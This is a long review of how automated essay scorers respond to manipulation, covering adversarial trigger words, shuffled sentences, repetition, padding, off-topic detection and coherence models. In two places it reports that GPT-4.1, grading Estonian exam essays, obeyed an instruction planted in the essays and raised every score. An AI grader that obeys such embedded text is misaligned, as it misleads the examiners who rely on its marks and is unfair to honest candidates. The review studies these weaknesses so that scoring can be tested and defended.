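Singla and colleagues used a program to search for words that would raise or lower an essay's score when added to it. The program began with the word "the" repeated a few times, then replaced each copy with whichever word moved the score furthest in the chosen direction. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" to essays for one prompt raised SkipFlow's scores by half the mark range on average. Across the five prompts they report, the best three-word strings raised the scores of between 41 and 100 percent of essays, depending on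 the scorer and the prompt. Many of the effective words were rare in the training essays and happened to occur mostly in essays with a particular mark, so the networks had learned a coincidental link between the word and the mark.

Finding such strings requires access to the network's internals, which a test taker doesn't have. But about 80 percent of the strings also worked on other prompts, so someone with that access could find them once and pass them on.

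Two expert raters compared 50 altered essays from each test with their originals. They agreed every time that the score should fall for shuffled sentences, deleted words and false facts. As in the survey, they knew which version had been altered.

The bag-of-words explanation fits these three scorers better than it fits fine-tuned encoders in general. Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, object that integrated gradients credits each word separately and ignores how words interact, so it can miss a scorer's use of syntax or cohesion. When they swapped the positions of 30 percent of the words in half of an essay's sentences, scores from a fine-tuned BERT fell by 1.26 points on a scale from 1 to 5. A true bag-of-words scorer would have given the same score. The main BERT scorer in the 2021 study seems to have used BERT's original word representations without fine-tuning, which may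 explain part of the difference, although Singla and colleagues also tried fine-tuning and report no significant change in their results.

### Fine-tuned encoders

More recent results also show that encoders respond strongly to word order within a sentence. Ravindran and Choi (2025) tested a DeBERTa scorer on the PERSUADE 2.0 essays. The scorer is a fine-tuned encoder with a regression head, although "LLM" in the paper's title may suggest a generative model such as GPT or Claude. It reads only the essay, without a rubric. They trained it on 15,528 essays and tested it on another 10,356, and it reached a QWK of 0.87 on a scale from 1 to 6. Then they altered every test essay and scored it again.

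| Alteration | All essays | Human mark 1 | Mark 2 | Mark 3 | Mark 4 | Mark 5 | Mark 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words scrambled | −2.10 | −0.39 | −1.08 | −1.86 | −2.69 | −3.59 | −4.29 |
| Newline-separated spans scrambled | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Essay doubled | +0.93 | +0.82 | +0.91 | +0.99 | +1.04 | +0.78 | +0.27 |
| Essay tripled | +1.28 | +1.12 | +1.42 | +1.49 | +1.33 | +0.71 | +0.01 |

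Scrambling the words lowered nearly all essays' scores to the bottom of the scale, so good essays lost the most points.

Ravindran and Choi call the second alteration sentence scrambling but note that the program moved the stretches of text between line breaks. In a student essay these are often whole paragraphs, so most neighbouring sentences stayed together, and an essay typed as a single block didn't change at all. The average change of −0.06 shows that paragraph order has little effect on this scorer, but it is weaker evidence about sentence order. The standard deviation was only 0.2, so few essays can have moved by even half a point.

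Wang, Hu and Zhao ran the stronger test. They fine-tuned BERT and two of its variants, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on 9,900 TOEFL essays that human raters had graded low, medium or high. They then shuffled the sentences of 1,100 other essays, first within each paragraph and then across the whole essay. They calculated a score from 1 to 5 by giving the three grades values of 1, 3 and 5 and weighting each value by the probability the model assigned to that grade. After the full shuffle, DeBERTa's scores fell by 0.06, RoBERTa's by 0.02 and BERT's by 0.01. On a second set of essays, written by school students learning English, the drops were between 0.02 and 0.10.

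A small effect from shuffling sentences could go unnoticed if a scorer is very confident, because its probabilities hardly change until an essay is close to the border between two bands. But swapping words lowered the same scorers' scores by more than a point, so the measure can detect damage. These encoders depend heavily on whether each sentence is well formed and very little on sentence order.

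The gains from repetition are more worrying in practice, since copying and pasting takes no skill. Doubling the essay raised the rounded score by at least one point for nearly 80 percent of essays, and by two points for around 10 percent. Tripling it raised about half of the essays by one point and 40 percent by two. Essays with human marks from 2 to 4 gained the most, and a pass mark is likely to fall in that range. The best essays, marked 6, gained 0.27 points from doubling but only 0.01 from tripling. When tripled, the longest of them may have been far longer than anything in the training data.

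The machine probably overmarks by more than these score changes. Ravindran and Choi did not collect new human marks, but people are unlikely to give a doubled essay a higher mark, and people in the 2020 survey took off about 16 percent when only some sentences were repeated. However, a simple program can catch an exact copy, as Ravindran and Choi acknowledge, though not the reworded copies from the e-rater study.

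The gain from repeating an essay should be smaller if the grader cuts off long texts. Ravindran and Choi gave their scorer the whole text, and even the longest essay, once tripled, fit within the limit they calculated for the model. A grader that cuts essays off after 512 tokens, as Ormerod and Kehat's DeBERTa did, never receives most of the second copy of a long essay.

Padding essays with impressive language lowered their scores. Ravindran and Choi took the 100 words most typical of high-scoring essays and added ten of them at random to the end of each essay, which lowered scores by 0.09. Adding ten words typical of low-scoring essays, many of them misspelled, lowered scores by 0.13. Adding a paragraph of grand but empty sentences about "conceptual dynamics" lowered them by 0.05. This agrees with a 2021 result from Singla and colleagues, in which obscure words in BABEL essays, such as "legerdemain",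 had negative attributions and common words, such as "celebration", had positive ones.

Ravindran and Choi tested only one paragraph and one number of added words, and they chose the words by how often they occur in good essays. The 2021 search chose words by their effect on the scorer, which is a much stronger attack. The 2025 result therefore doesn't show that a DeBERTa scorer has no words that would fool it.

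### Generative-model scorers

Wang, Hu and Zhao also had four generative models mark the shuffled TOEFL essays without giving them any marked examples. The table compares these models with the three encoders.

| Scorer | QWK on original essays | Shuffled within paragraphs | Shuffled across the essay | Words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.736 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −1.26 |
| RoBERTa | 0.739 | −0.19 | −0.02 | −1.13 |
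| DeBERTa | 0.741 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −1.24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.408 | −0.31 | −0.42 | −0.59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.380 | −0.24 | −0.29 | −0.80 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.297 | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.17 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 0.390 | −0.15 | −0.19 | −0.41 |

All four generative models lowered their scores more for a full shuffle than for a shuffle within paragraphs. They also reacted to the full shuffle more than any encoder did, even though they agreed with the human marks much less. High agreement on ordinary essays therefore doesn't indicate whether a scorer uses sentence order. Wang, Hu and Zhao also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a few hundred marked essays, and report that its agreement with the human marks came close to BERT's and that it still responded to the alterations.

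The drops are probably still too small. Survey participants took an average of 24 percent off shuffled essays, which would lower a mark of 3 by about 0.7 points. The largest average drop in the table is 0.42. This is a rough comparison, because the participants read different essays and no human marked the shuffled TOEFL essays.

GPT-4 Turbo's written comments gave even less sign of the damage. Wang, Hu and Zhao had the model write feedback on original and altered essays from the second collection, then asked three trained annotators whether they could detect the alteration from the feedback alone. They detected swapped words in 80 percent of cases but a full shuffle in only 20 percent, which is about five cases out of 25, as the 200 pairs of comments were spread over eight alterations. One likely reason is that the model also criticised the organisation of most of the original essays, so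 its complaints about the shuffled ones did not stand out.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this experiment by having a generative model mark full essays with shuffled sentences or paragraphs. Current models are several generations newer than GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 and may well do better, but their closer agreement with human marks does not show whether they do.

More recent evidence on padding and off-topic text comes from Walsh and Ivan, who tested a scorer that uses GPT-5-series models to detect specific features in an answer, such as a suggestion for resolving a conflict. A regression formula then turns those features into a score from 1 to 5. The developers built the system with 26,571 human-marked answers from 910 students. Walsh and Ivan tested it on the 545 answers described in the previous section.

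| Alteration | Average words | Mean score | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 | |
| Answer repeated | 107.4 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Sentence added to name the skill tested | 61.6 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Description of the situation restated | 95.7 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock phrase added | 66.0 | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Paired with a question on the same skill | 54.0 | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Paired with a question on a different skill | 54.0 | 1.69 | −1.33 |

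Repeating the answer lowered the score, the opposite of what happened with DeBERTa. A second copy makes the answer longer but adds no new way of resolving a conflict, so the features the system uses should stay much the same. That may explain why repetition didn't raise the score, but it doesn't explain the drop. Walsh and Ivan attribute the drop to the answer becoming less clear.

The only padding that helped was a stock phrase promising to act respectfully and without judging anyone. It raised the mean score by 0.17 points and narrowed the spread of scores, so weak answers probably gained more than strong ones. Walsh and Ivan note that the phrase contains a little relevant content. They tried only one such phrase, and a candidate who has memorised several might gain more.

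Text added to an essay can also be an instruction to the grader, and a generative model without safeguards may follow it. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) added such an instruction to each of 100 Estonian school essays, and GPT-4.1 raised every score, by an average of 6.43 points out of 27.

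Off-topic answers lost the most in Walsh and Ivan's test, but how much they lost depended on how close the new question was to the original. The share of answers that got the lowest possible mark rose from 3.7 to 35.0 percent when they were paired with a question on a different skill, but only to 13.2 percent with another question on the same skill. In the same-skill case, the answers kept about two-thirds of the points they had earned above the minimum (1.38 out of 2.11). Some of those points may be deserved, but nobody can tell how many without human marks for the mismatched pairs. Still, a candidate with a memorised answer on the right general theme could expect a middling mark from this system.

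An essay grader might not do as well. An answer of 54 words has almost no structure to disturb, and Walsh and Ivan did not test shuffling. Their system is designed to ignore writing quality, because the test measures personal and professional skills. Random typing errors in 30 percent of the characters lowered the mean score by only 0.13 points, and so small a drop would be a serious fault in a writing test. They tested only one system, and both researchers work for the company that runs the test.

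Another generative grader was more lenient with irrelevant text. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a general-purpose model graded short answers on a five-category scale and labelled many answers partially correct that humans had called irrelevant. It did much better when the only choices were right and wrong. A model that can mark an answer wrong may therefore still give it some credit when the scale allows partial marks, as essay scales do.

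## Checking whether the essay answers the prompt

If a grader gives partial marks for irrelevant text, a separate check has to catch essays written for another prompt. This check scores each essay's relevance and flags the essay if the score is too low. Some checks compare the essay only with the text of the prompt. Others also need a few hundred earlier essays on the same prompt, which don't exist for a new prompt.

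### Scoring word overlap

The simplest checks measure how much vocabulary the essay and the prompt share. Like e-rater's vocabulary-match features, they first give each word a weight, called tf-idf, that is high if the word is frequent in the text but rare elsewhere. Higgins, Burstein and Attali (2006), in *Identifying off-topic student essays without topic-specific training data*, used this version:

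weight = (1 + log tf) × log(D / df)

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the text, D is the number of documents in a large reference collection, and df is the number of those documents that contain the word. The program leaves out words such as "the" and "with", which say nothing about the topic. It then compares the two lists of weights by their cosine:

cosine = (p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …) / (√(p₁² + p₂² + …) × √(e₁² + e₂² + …))

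where pᵢ and eᵢ are the weights of word i in the prompt and the essay. The cosine is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they have the same words in the same proportions.

As an example, we can use the four-sentence essay on cars from the earlier sections, counting "cars" as "car", "closed" as "close" and so on. (Higgins and colleagues matched only exact forms.) We assume that the collection has 1,000 documents, that "use", "close", "example" and "free" each occur in 100 of them, and that every other word occurs in 10. With logarithms to base 10, a word that occurs once in a text has a weight of 1 if it is one of those four and 2 otherwise. A second occurrence multiplies the weight by 1.30.

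| Word | Essay | "Should towns limit car use?" | "Should bus travel in towns be free?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| town | 2.60 | 2 | 2 |
| car | 2.60 | 2 | 0 |
| limit | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| use | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bus, travel | 0 | 0 | 2 each |
| free | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| road | 2.60 | 0 | 0 |
| close | 1.30 | 0 | 0 |
| example | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| centre, fill, air, smoke, noise, street, quiet | 2 each | 0 | 0 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 7.48 | 3.61 | 3.61 |

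For the first prompt, the products add up to 15.41, and the cosine is 15.41 / (7.48 × 3.61), or 0.57. For the second prompt, only "town" matches, and the cosine is 0.19. If the second prompt didn't mention towns, its cosine would be 0, the same as for a prompt about school uniforms, even though cars have far more to do with buses than with uniforms.

### Wrong topic or bad faith

Higgins and colleagues worked on Criterion, an online writing service from ETS that uses e-rater. Its existing relevance check needed 200 to 300 marked essays per prompt, but teachers could add their own prompts at any time, so the researchers wanted a check that could work from the prompt's text.

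They also wanted to separate two kinds of off-topic essay. An unexpected-topic essay is a proper essay, perhaps a very good one, on some other subject. A student can submit one by accidentally pasting in the wrong file. A bad-faith essay makes no attempt at the task. Its writer copies out the prompt or, more often, enters something unrelated out of boredom or hostility. One test taker wrote a friendly letter to the computer explaining that her school did not require this part of the test.

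The wrong-topic essays came from a set of 8,000 honest essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, about 225 on each of 36 prompts. An essay on one prompt counted as off-topic for another. The bad-faith essays were 1,288 real essays from the GMAT business school test, 539 from the GRE and 1,311 from TOEFL, all scored 0 by humans. An annotator read them to remove essays that had scored 0 for other reasons.

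Two of the checks use earlier essays on the same prompt. The older one, already in use in Criterion, calculates the new essay's cosine similarity to the prompt and its highest cosine similarity to any earlier essay. It standardises both figures against those of the earlier essays and flags the new essay if both are too far from the mean.

The newer one looks for words that are typical of this prompt and uncommon on others. It averages a weight over all N words of the essay:

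index = [√(S₁(1 − G₁)) + √(S₂(1 − G₂)) + … + √(S_N(1 − G_N))] / N

The weight of word i is √(Sᵢ(1 − Gᵢ)), where Sᵢ is how common the word is in essays on this prompt and Gᵢ is how common it is in essays on all prompts, both from 0 to 1. If "car" and "school" both have an S of 0.8, but G is 0.05 for "car" and 0.6 for "school", then "car" has a weight of 0.87 and "school" only 0.57, because students write about school whatever the question. If the cutoff is set at the fifth percentile of the earlier essays' values, the false positive rate on those essays is 5 percent.

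The third check needs no earlier essays on the prompt. It has one part for each kind of off-topic essay.

To find wrong-topic essays, Higgins and colleagues' method compares each essay with its own prompt and 34 reference prompts, then ranks all 35 prompts by their cosine similarity to the essay. It flags the essay if the essay's own prompt is not in the top ten. Higgins and colleagues used a ranking because a fixed cutoff had not worked. Essays vary widely in their similarity to the correct prompt, and words such as "agree" and "opinion" appear in essays on any subject.

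A classifier for bad-faith essays uses five measures: the essay's cosine similarity to the prompt, the number of content words, the share of those words that are not in the prompt, the ratio of different words to total words, and the frequency of expressions such as "hello", "thanks" or the name of the test. It has to be trained on examples of bad-faith essays, but these can be responses to other prompts.

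| Check | Honest essays flagged | Wrong-topic essays missed | Bad-faith essays missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from earlier essays and prompt | 5.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Words typical of the prompt | 4.7% | 28.2% | 16.8% |
| Ranking and bad-faith classifier, no earlier essays | 6.8–9.6% | 22.9% | 25.7% |

The false positive rate in the last row is a range because it depends on how many honest essays both parts flag. Higgins and colleagues prefer the second check wherever enough earlier essays exist, since wrongly telling students that their essays are off topic is worse than missing an off-topic essay. Where only the third check is available, they suggest asking students to confirm that they submitted the right essay before rejecting it.

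The cutoff explains most of the 22.9 percent. The check still ranks all 35 prompts when an essay is unrelated to any of them, so the assigned prompt lands in the top ten by chance 10 times in 35, or 29 percent of the time. A stricter cutoff would catch more of these essays but would also flag more essays that do answer the prompt.

The classifier missed 12.7 percent of the bad-faith GMAT essays and 36.8 percent of the bad-faith TOEFL essays. It also wrongly flagged 0.9 percent of the honest essays in the GMAT version and 5.9 percent in the TOEFL version. These figures may overstate the classifier's accuracy. All the honest essays came from schoolchildren and all the bad-faith ones from people taking admission or language tests, so it may have partly learned to tell the two groups apart.

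### Short prompts

Many exam prompts are a single sentence, which gives a checker few words to compare with the essay. In *Off-topic essay detection using short prompt texts*, Louis and Higgins (2010) measured the effect of short prompts on four types of essay from TOEFL and the GRE. They compared each essay with its assigned prompt and nine reference prompts, and flagged it unless the assigned prompt was the most similar. For each of seven prompts per type, they tested 350 essays written for that prompt and 350 written for other prompts.

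| Task | Writers | Average content words in prompt | Honest essays flagged | Off-topic essays missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a text and a lecture | English learners | 276 | 0.7% | 11.8% |
| Discuss an argument | Graduate applicants | 60 | 0.2% | 6.2% |
| Discuss an opinion | Graduate applicants | 13 | 2.9% | 8.9% |
| Discuss an opinion | English learners | 9 | 9.7% | 11.1% |

The miss rate is again close to the one in ten expected by chance with ten prompts. The false positive rate depends heavily on the length of the prompt and on the writer's English.

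Louis and Higgins tried two remedies. The first expanded the prompt with related words. For a prompt claiming that people used to be more friendly, the program might add other forms of the word ("friendliness"), synonyms, words used in similar contexts ("polite", "hostile"), or words people name when asked what "friendly" brings to mind ("smile"). Each original word counted 20 times as much as an added one, which limited the harm from bad additions. The second remedy corrected misspelled words in the essay, but only those that resembled a word in the prompt or its expansion.

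Spelling correction helped most with the learners' essays, cutting their false positive rate from 9.7 to 5.4 percent. Combining it with expansion lowered the rate to 4.7 percent. For the graduate applicants, spelling correction made little difference, but word associations reduced the rate from 2.9 to 1.6 percent. With both remedies, the check missed slightly more of the off-topic essays assigned to the learners' prompts, 12.0 percent compared with 11.1 percent before.

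Without these remedies, the errors fall mainly on honest students who spell badly, and nothing in their essays is off topic.

### Grading relevance by degrees

An essay can also answer only part of a question or drift away from it. For *Modeling Prompt Adherence in Student Essays*, Persing and Ng (2014) had annotators score 830 essays by university students learning English. The scale ran in half-point steps from 1, for an essay completely off topic, to 4, for one that fully addressed the prompt and stayed on topic. *ICLE++* (2026), a newer collection of essays from the same source with scores for ten traits, keeps these descriptions.

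One of the 13 prompts, adapted from Marx, asked whether television had replaced religion as the opium of the masses. Some students just listed the evils of television. Their essays share many words with the prompt but do not answer it.

Persing and Ng fitted a separate regression for each prompt. Its measures included common words and phrases, keywords they chose by hand for each part of the prompt, and topics that a program found by grouping words that occur together. They included the topics to account for relevant ideas that a prompt does not mention, such as "patriotism" in an essay on whether armies should be fully professional. They also rated the relevance of 100 topics per prompt by hand.

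The full system's predictions correlated with the human scores at 0.360, compared with 0.233 for a simpler system that used only word similarity. But the full system gave the wrong score to 48.8 percent of essays. A program that gave every essay a 4 would have been wrong slightly less often, 46.6 percent of the time, because 443 of the 830 essays had a human score of 4.

The human scores are much of the problem. Annotators' scores correlated at only 0.243 on the 707 essays that more than one of them read. No essay scored below 2, so the data contain no completely off-topic essays, and the system had almost no weak ones to learn from. One version predicted scores above 3.37 for half of the essays with a human score of 2. Such a system might help with feedback, but it's no use for filtering out off-prompt essays.

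Cummins, Yannakoudakis and Briscoe (2016), in *Unsupervised Modeling of Topical Relevance in L2 Learner Text*, came fairly close to this result on the same essays without training on any scores. Their program searches Wikipedia with the whole prompt, takes the best-matching articles and picks out words that occur in them more often than expected by chance. It adds the top 200 words to the prompt and calculates the tf-idf cosine similarity between the expanded prompt and the essay. This similarity had a correlation of 0.277 with human scores, compared with 0.261 for the unexpanded prompt.

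Searching Wikipedia with the whole prompt helps identify which sense of a word is meant. For a prompt with the claim that feminists had harmed the cause of women, a method based on the words' immediate neighbours produced "symptom", "disease" and "infect", apparently because of "cause" and "harm". The Wikipedia search produced "feminism", "gender" and "oppress". But results varied widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. The rank correlation was 0.03 on 43 essays about one prompt and 0.60 on 28 essays about another.

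Cummins and colleagues then added relevance measures to a feature-based scorer and tested it on 2,316 essays from the IELTS English exam. On prompts absent from its training data, the scorer's correlation with examiners' scores rose from 0.665 to 0.687. On familiar prompts it hardly changed (0.686 to 0.691), probably because the scorer had already learned which words good answers to those prompts contain. Relevance measures seem most useful for new prompts, which have no earlier essays to train a check on.

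### Checking sentence by sentence

A score for the whole essay can miss a middle that is unrelated to the prompt. The next table uses the same weights as before to compare the prompt with the car essay and with the version from the second section that has two sentences about school clothes in place of the middle.

| Text | Honest essay | Middle replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
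| Sentence 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sentence 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence 4 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Whole essay | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Half of the second essay is off-topic, yet its overall score is only 0.05 lower. Scoring each sentence separately reveals the off-topic sentences in the middle, but it also gives 0 to the relevant example of the quiet street, because word overlap alone can't distinguish an example from a digression.

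Rei and Cummins (2016), in *Sentence Similarity Measures for Fine-Grained Estimation of Topical Relevance in Learner Essays*, looked for a better sentence measure. They used word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words that occur in similar contexts, so that "street" can match "town". Adding up the vectors of a sentence's words gives a vector for the sentence, but it counts "the" as much as "professor". They therefore learned a weight for each word from ordinary English text. Their program took a sentence u, a sentence v from nearby and a random sentence z, and adjusted the weights to reduce

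cost = max(−u·v + u·z, 0)

where u·v is the cosine between u and v. This makes sentences from the same passage more alike and unrelated sentences less alike. Words such as "film" and "studio" ended up with high weights, and "which" and "although" with negative ones.

No public dataset had human relevance scores for single sentences, so Rei and Cummins tested whether a measure could pick out the prompt a sentence was written for. They used one set of 60 detailed prompts, which averaged 107 words, and another of 13 short prompts, which averaged 19.

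| Method | Correct, detailed prompts | Correct, short prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the commonest prompt | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| Tf-idf | 37.2% | 32.3% |
| Word vectors, equal weights | 14.1% | 32.8% |
| Word vectors, learned weights | 24.2% | 51.5% |
| Tf-idf and learned weights combined | 32.6% | 49.8% |

Matching exact words works best when the prompt contains names and details that the answer should repeat, and matching related words works best when the prompt only opens a discussion. Combining the two came second on both sets, so it is the safer choice for a test with both kinds of prompt.

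Even the best method chose the wrong prompt for about half or more of the sentences, so one low-scoring sentence is a poor reason to flag an essay. In a genuine essay on whether university degrees prepare students for real life, a sentence about the agony of waiting for results scored 0.085, while a sentence about the subjects students must take scored 0.382. A long run of low scores between a relevant opening and ending would be stronger evidence, though Rei and Cummins did not test such a rule.

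### Embeddings and language models as relevance judges

Newer checks use an encoder to turn a whole text into one vector, called an embedding. In *Graded Relevance Scoring of Written Essays with Dense Retrieval* (2024), Albatarni, Eltanbouly and Elsayed averaged the embeddings of marked essays at each relevance level, then gave a new essay the level whose average was nearest to its own embedding. With this method, nobody has to decide what mark a given similarity to the prompt should earn, but it needs essays that humans have marked for relevance. Mahalanobis-distance detection, covered in a later section, also compares an essay's vector with those of earlier essays.

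A developer can also train a relevance check without human marks, by labelling each essay as a match with its own prompt and a mismatch with a randomly chosen one. Nam (2025), in *Domain-Adaptive Automated Essay Scoring with Topic Relevance Learning*, trained part of an essay scorer this way. However, most random prompts are on a very different subject from the essay, so the model gets little training on mismatches where the subjects are similar.

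Qwaider, Chirkunov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Prompt Relevance of Arabic Essays*, compared embeddings with small language models (0.5 to 6.7 billion parameters) for judging whether an essay is relevant to its prompt. Each language model received a prompt, an essay and two worked examples, and had to answer yes or no. The embedding check counted an essay as relevant if its cosine similarity with the prompt was above 0.5. A third method fine-tuned the embedding model on 4,560 matched and mismatched prompt-essay pairs, using essays written by GPT-4o.

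Half of the test pairs were mismatches, so guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. The five-prompt set below includes the essays on the two similar prompts, which are about telecommunications and technology.

| Check | GPT-4o essays | Student essays, two similar prompts | Student essays, five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, cutoff of 0.5 | 95% | 89% | 91% |
| Embeddings, fine-tuned | 98% | 86% | 91% |
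| Falcon-H1, 1.5 billion parameters | 97% | 88% | 95% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 97% | 90% | 92% |
| Jais, 6.7 billion | 91% | 81% | 81% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 81% | 61% | 60% |

The best language models did slightly better than a plain cutoff on the five-prompt set, but not noticeably better on the similar prompts. Falcon-H1 took about 50 times as long to run as the embedding model. Fine-tuning on essays written by GPT-4o improved results on other GPT-4o essays but not on students' essays.

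These results are not clearly better than those from 2010. With equal numbers of honest and off-topic essays, Louis and Higgins's word-overlap check with both remedies correctly classified about 92 percent of learners' essays and 95 percent of graduate applicants' essays. The comparison is rough because the languages, prompts and writers differ. Much larger language models may well do better than the ones in the table.

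Qwaider and colleagues also made the test easier than real marking by leaving out the essays on which a judge would be most useful. They excluded the 65 essays in one collection that human annotators had called partially relevant, a third of the total, and essays in the other collection that referred to more than one prompt. A language model that reads the essay may also follow an instruction hidden in it, as GPT-4.1 did when it graded Estonian exams.

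Expanding the prompt helped in 2010 but mostly made results worse here. GPT-4o added five subheadings to each prompt, with five likely words under each. On the two similar prompts, the average cosine for matching essays fell from 0.63 to 0.58, the average for mismatched essays rose from 0.34 to 0.46, and the cutoff's accuracy dropped from 89 to 71 percent. An embedding already connects related words, so expansion has less to add. Expansion is also likely to add many of the same words to two prompts about technology, which makes them harder to tell apart.

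### What relevance checks get wrong

Copying the prompt defeats a check that looks only for high similarity. Typing "Should towns limit car use?" three times gives a cosine of exactly 1 with that prompt, while the honest essay scored 0.57. Ranking doesn't help either, because the copied prompt comes first. In Higgins and colleagues' tests, a classifier for bad-faith essays that used only similarity to the prompt flagged 13.2 percent of honest essays in the GMAT version, compared with 0.9 percent for a classifier that used the full set of measures. Honest essays fall between copied prompts, which have very high similarity, and irrelevant musings, which have very low similarity. The share of words that don't come from the prompt is better at separating copies from honest essays, and it still works if the student retypes the prompt with a few mistakes.

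Checks can also mistake an honest essay for an off-prompt one if it takes an unusual approach. A student might answer the question about cars with a story about a grandmother who no longer dares to cross the street to the baker's. The check based on words typical of the prompt would give this essay a low value, because words that no earlier writer used have a weight of zero and lower the average. Collecting more essays helps only if some of them take the same approach. A language model could in principle recognise the story as an answer, but the Arabic study did not test essays of this kind.

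Mismatched essays are harder to detect when the prompts are close in subject, partly because an essay written for one prompt may still deserve some credit under another. This may be true of the answers that Walsh and Ivan paired with a different question on the same skill. A ranking check looks better than it is when the reference prompts come from unrelated subjects, so a tester should include pairs of prompts that a student could plausibly confuse. This matters most for memorised essays, which students are likely to prepare for a broad theme.

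An essay that passes a word-based check still passes after its sentences are shuffled, because the word counts are the same. With its sentences in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, the car essay still has a cosine of 0.57 with its prompt and the same rank among any set of reference prompts. Adding up word vectors gives the same total in any order, and scoring the sentences one at a time gives the same four scores in a different order. The output of an encoder or a language model could change, but a judge asked whether a shuffled essay is on topic should still answer yes, because it is. Catching the shuffle requires measuring how each sentence follows from the one before.

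## Checking whether the sentences follow a sensible order

A coherence check scores how well a text's sentences follow from one another, using cues such as which sentences are next to each other or which ideas come first.

### Similarity between neighbouring sentences

The simplest method assumes that neighbouring sentences in a coherent text are about similar things. Barzilay and Lapata (2008), in *Modeling Local Coherence*, describe a version that Foltz, Kintsch and Landauer introduced in 1998. The vector of a sentence is the mean of its word vectors. The program takes the cosine between each sentence and the next, then averages the cosines:

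coherence = [cos(s₁, s₂) + cos(s₂, s₃) + … + cos(sₙ₋₁, sₙ)] / (n − 1)

Barzilay and Lapata used vectors of 100 numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the first number stands for towns and roads and the second for noise and pollution. If "town" is (5, 1), "car" is (2, 7) and "centre" is (5, 1), and we ignore the other words, the vector for the first sentence of the car essay is their mean, (4, 3). Let the vectors for the other three sentences be (0, 5), (3, 4) and (5, 0). The cosine between the first two sentences is (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 5), or 0.60.

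| Order of sentences | Cosines between neighbours | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (original) | 0.60, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 3, 1, 4, 2 | 0.96, 0.80, 0 | 0.59 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 (reversed) | 0.60, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 2, 3, 1, 4 | 0.80, 0.96, 0.80 | 0.85 |

The shuffle lowers the score, as it should. But reversing the essay doesn't change the score, even though the essay now opens with "Therefore", because the cosine between two neighboring sentences is the same in either order. The score is highest when the most similar sentences are next to each other. Repetition also raises the score, because a sentence pasted in twice in a row has a cosine of 1 with its copy.

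The method still does well on random shuffles, which rarely leave neighbouring sentences together. Barzilay and Lapata tested it on news reports about earthquakes and official reports of aviation accidents, with 10 or 11 sentences on average. They made up to 20 shuffles of each text and paired each shuffle with the original. The similarity method scored the original higher in 81.0 percent of the earthquake pairs and 87.3 percent of the accident pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

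### The entity grid

Barzilay and Lapata's own method follows the people and things that a text mentions. A coherent text tends to stay with a few of them for several sentences, often as the grammatical subject, while a shuffled text drops them and picks them up again. The method has four steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each entity. Mark the entity S if it is the subject, O if it is the object, X if it has another role, and – if it is absent. If it has two roles in one sentence, S takes priority over O, and O over X.
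2. Go down each column and count the transitions between neighbouring sentences. "S –" means that the entity is a subject in one sentence and absent from the next. Four symbols give 16 possible transitions.
3. Divide each count by the total, so that the text becomes a list of 16 shares.
4. Learn a weight for each share from pairs of originals and shuffles, so that the weighted sum is higher for the original as often as possible.

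The best versions also used transitions across three sentences and counted frequently mentioned entities separately.

Here is the grid for the car essay, showing only the three entities that occur more than once. "Car" is marked X in the first sentence because it only modifies "use". The shuffled order is again 3, 1, 4, 2.

| Position | Town, original | Car, original | Road, original | Town, shuffled | Car, shuffled | Road, shuffled |
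|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | S | X | – | – | – | S |
| Second | – | S | – | S | X | – |
| Third | – | – | S | S | – | O |
| Fourth | S | – | O | – | S | – |

Each version has nine transitions. Grouping similar ones makes the difference easier to see:

| Transition | Original | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Entity stays (X S, S O, S S) | 2 | 1 |
| Entity appears (– S, – O, – X) | 2 | 4 |
| Entity disappears (S –, O –, X –) | 2 | 4 |
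| Entity absent from both sentences | 3 | 0 |

Suppose the program has learned a weight of 1 for transitions in which an entity stays, −0.5 for those in which it appears or disappears, and 0 for the rest. The original scores (2 − 2)/9, or 0, and the shuffled version scores (1 − 4)/9, or −0.33. The grid can also detect a reversal, because reversing the sentences turns "S –" into "– S". *Rethinking Coherence Modeling* (Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2020) tested an entity grid on Wall Street Journal articles. The grid scored the original above an exact reversal 76 percent of the time and above a random shuffle 82 percent of the time.

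In Barzilay and Lapata's tests, the full version was right for 87.2 percent of the earthquake pairs and 90.4 percent of the accident pairs. However, it needs a program that works out when two expressions, such as "Microsoft" and "the company", refer to the same thing. Such programs do little better than chance on shuffled text, so Barzilay and Lapata ran theirs on the originals before shuffling them. A grader that receives a shuffled essay doesn't have the original, so the fairer figures for it are the 83.0 and 89.9 percent scored by a version that only matches identical nouns.

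The grid also needs to be trained on text similar to the text it will assess. Training on earthquake reports and testing on accident reports cut accuracy to 67.0 percent, and the reverse gave 69.7 percent. Training on a mixture brought both figures to within two points of grids trained and tested on the same kind of report. A grid trained on news is therefore unlikely to work well on student essays.

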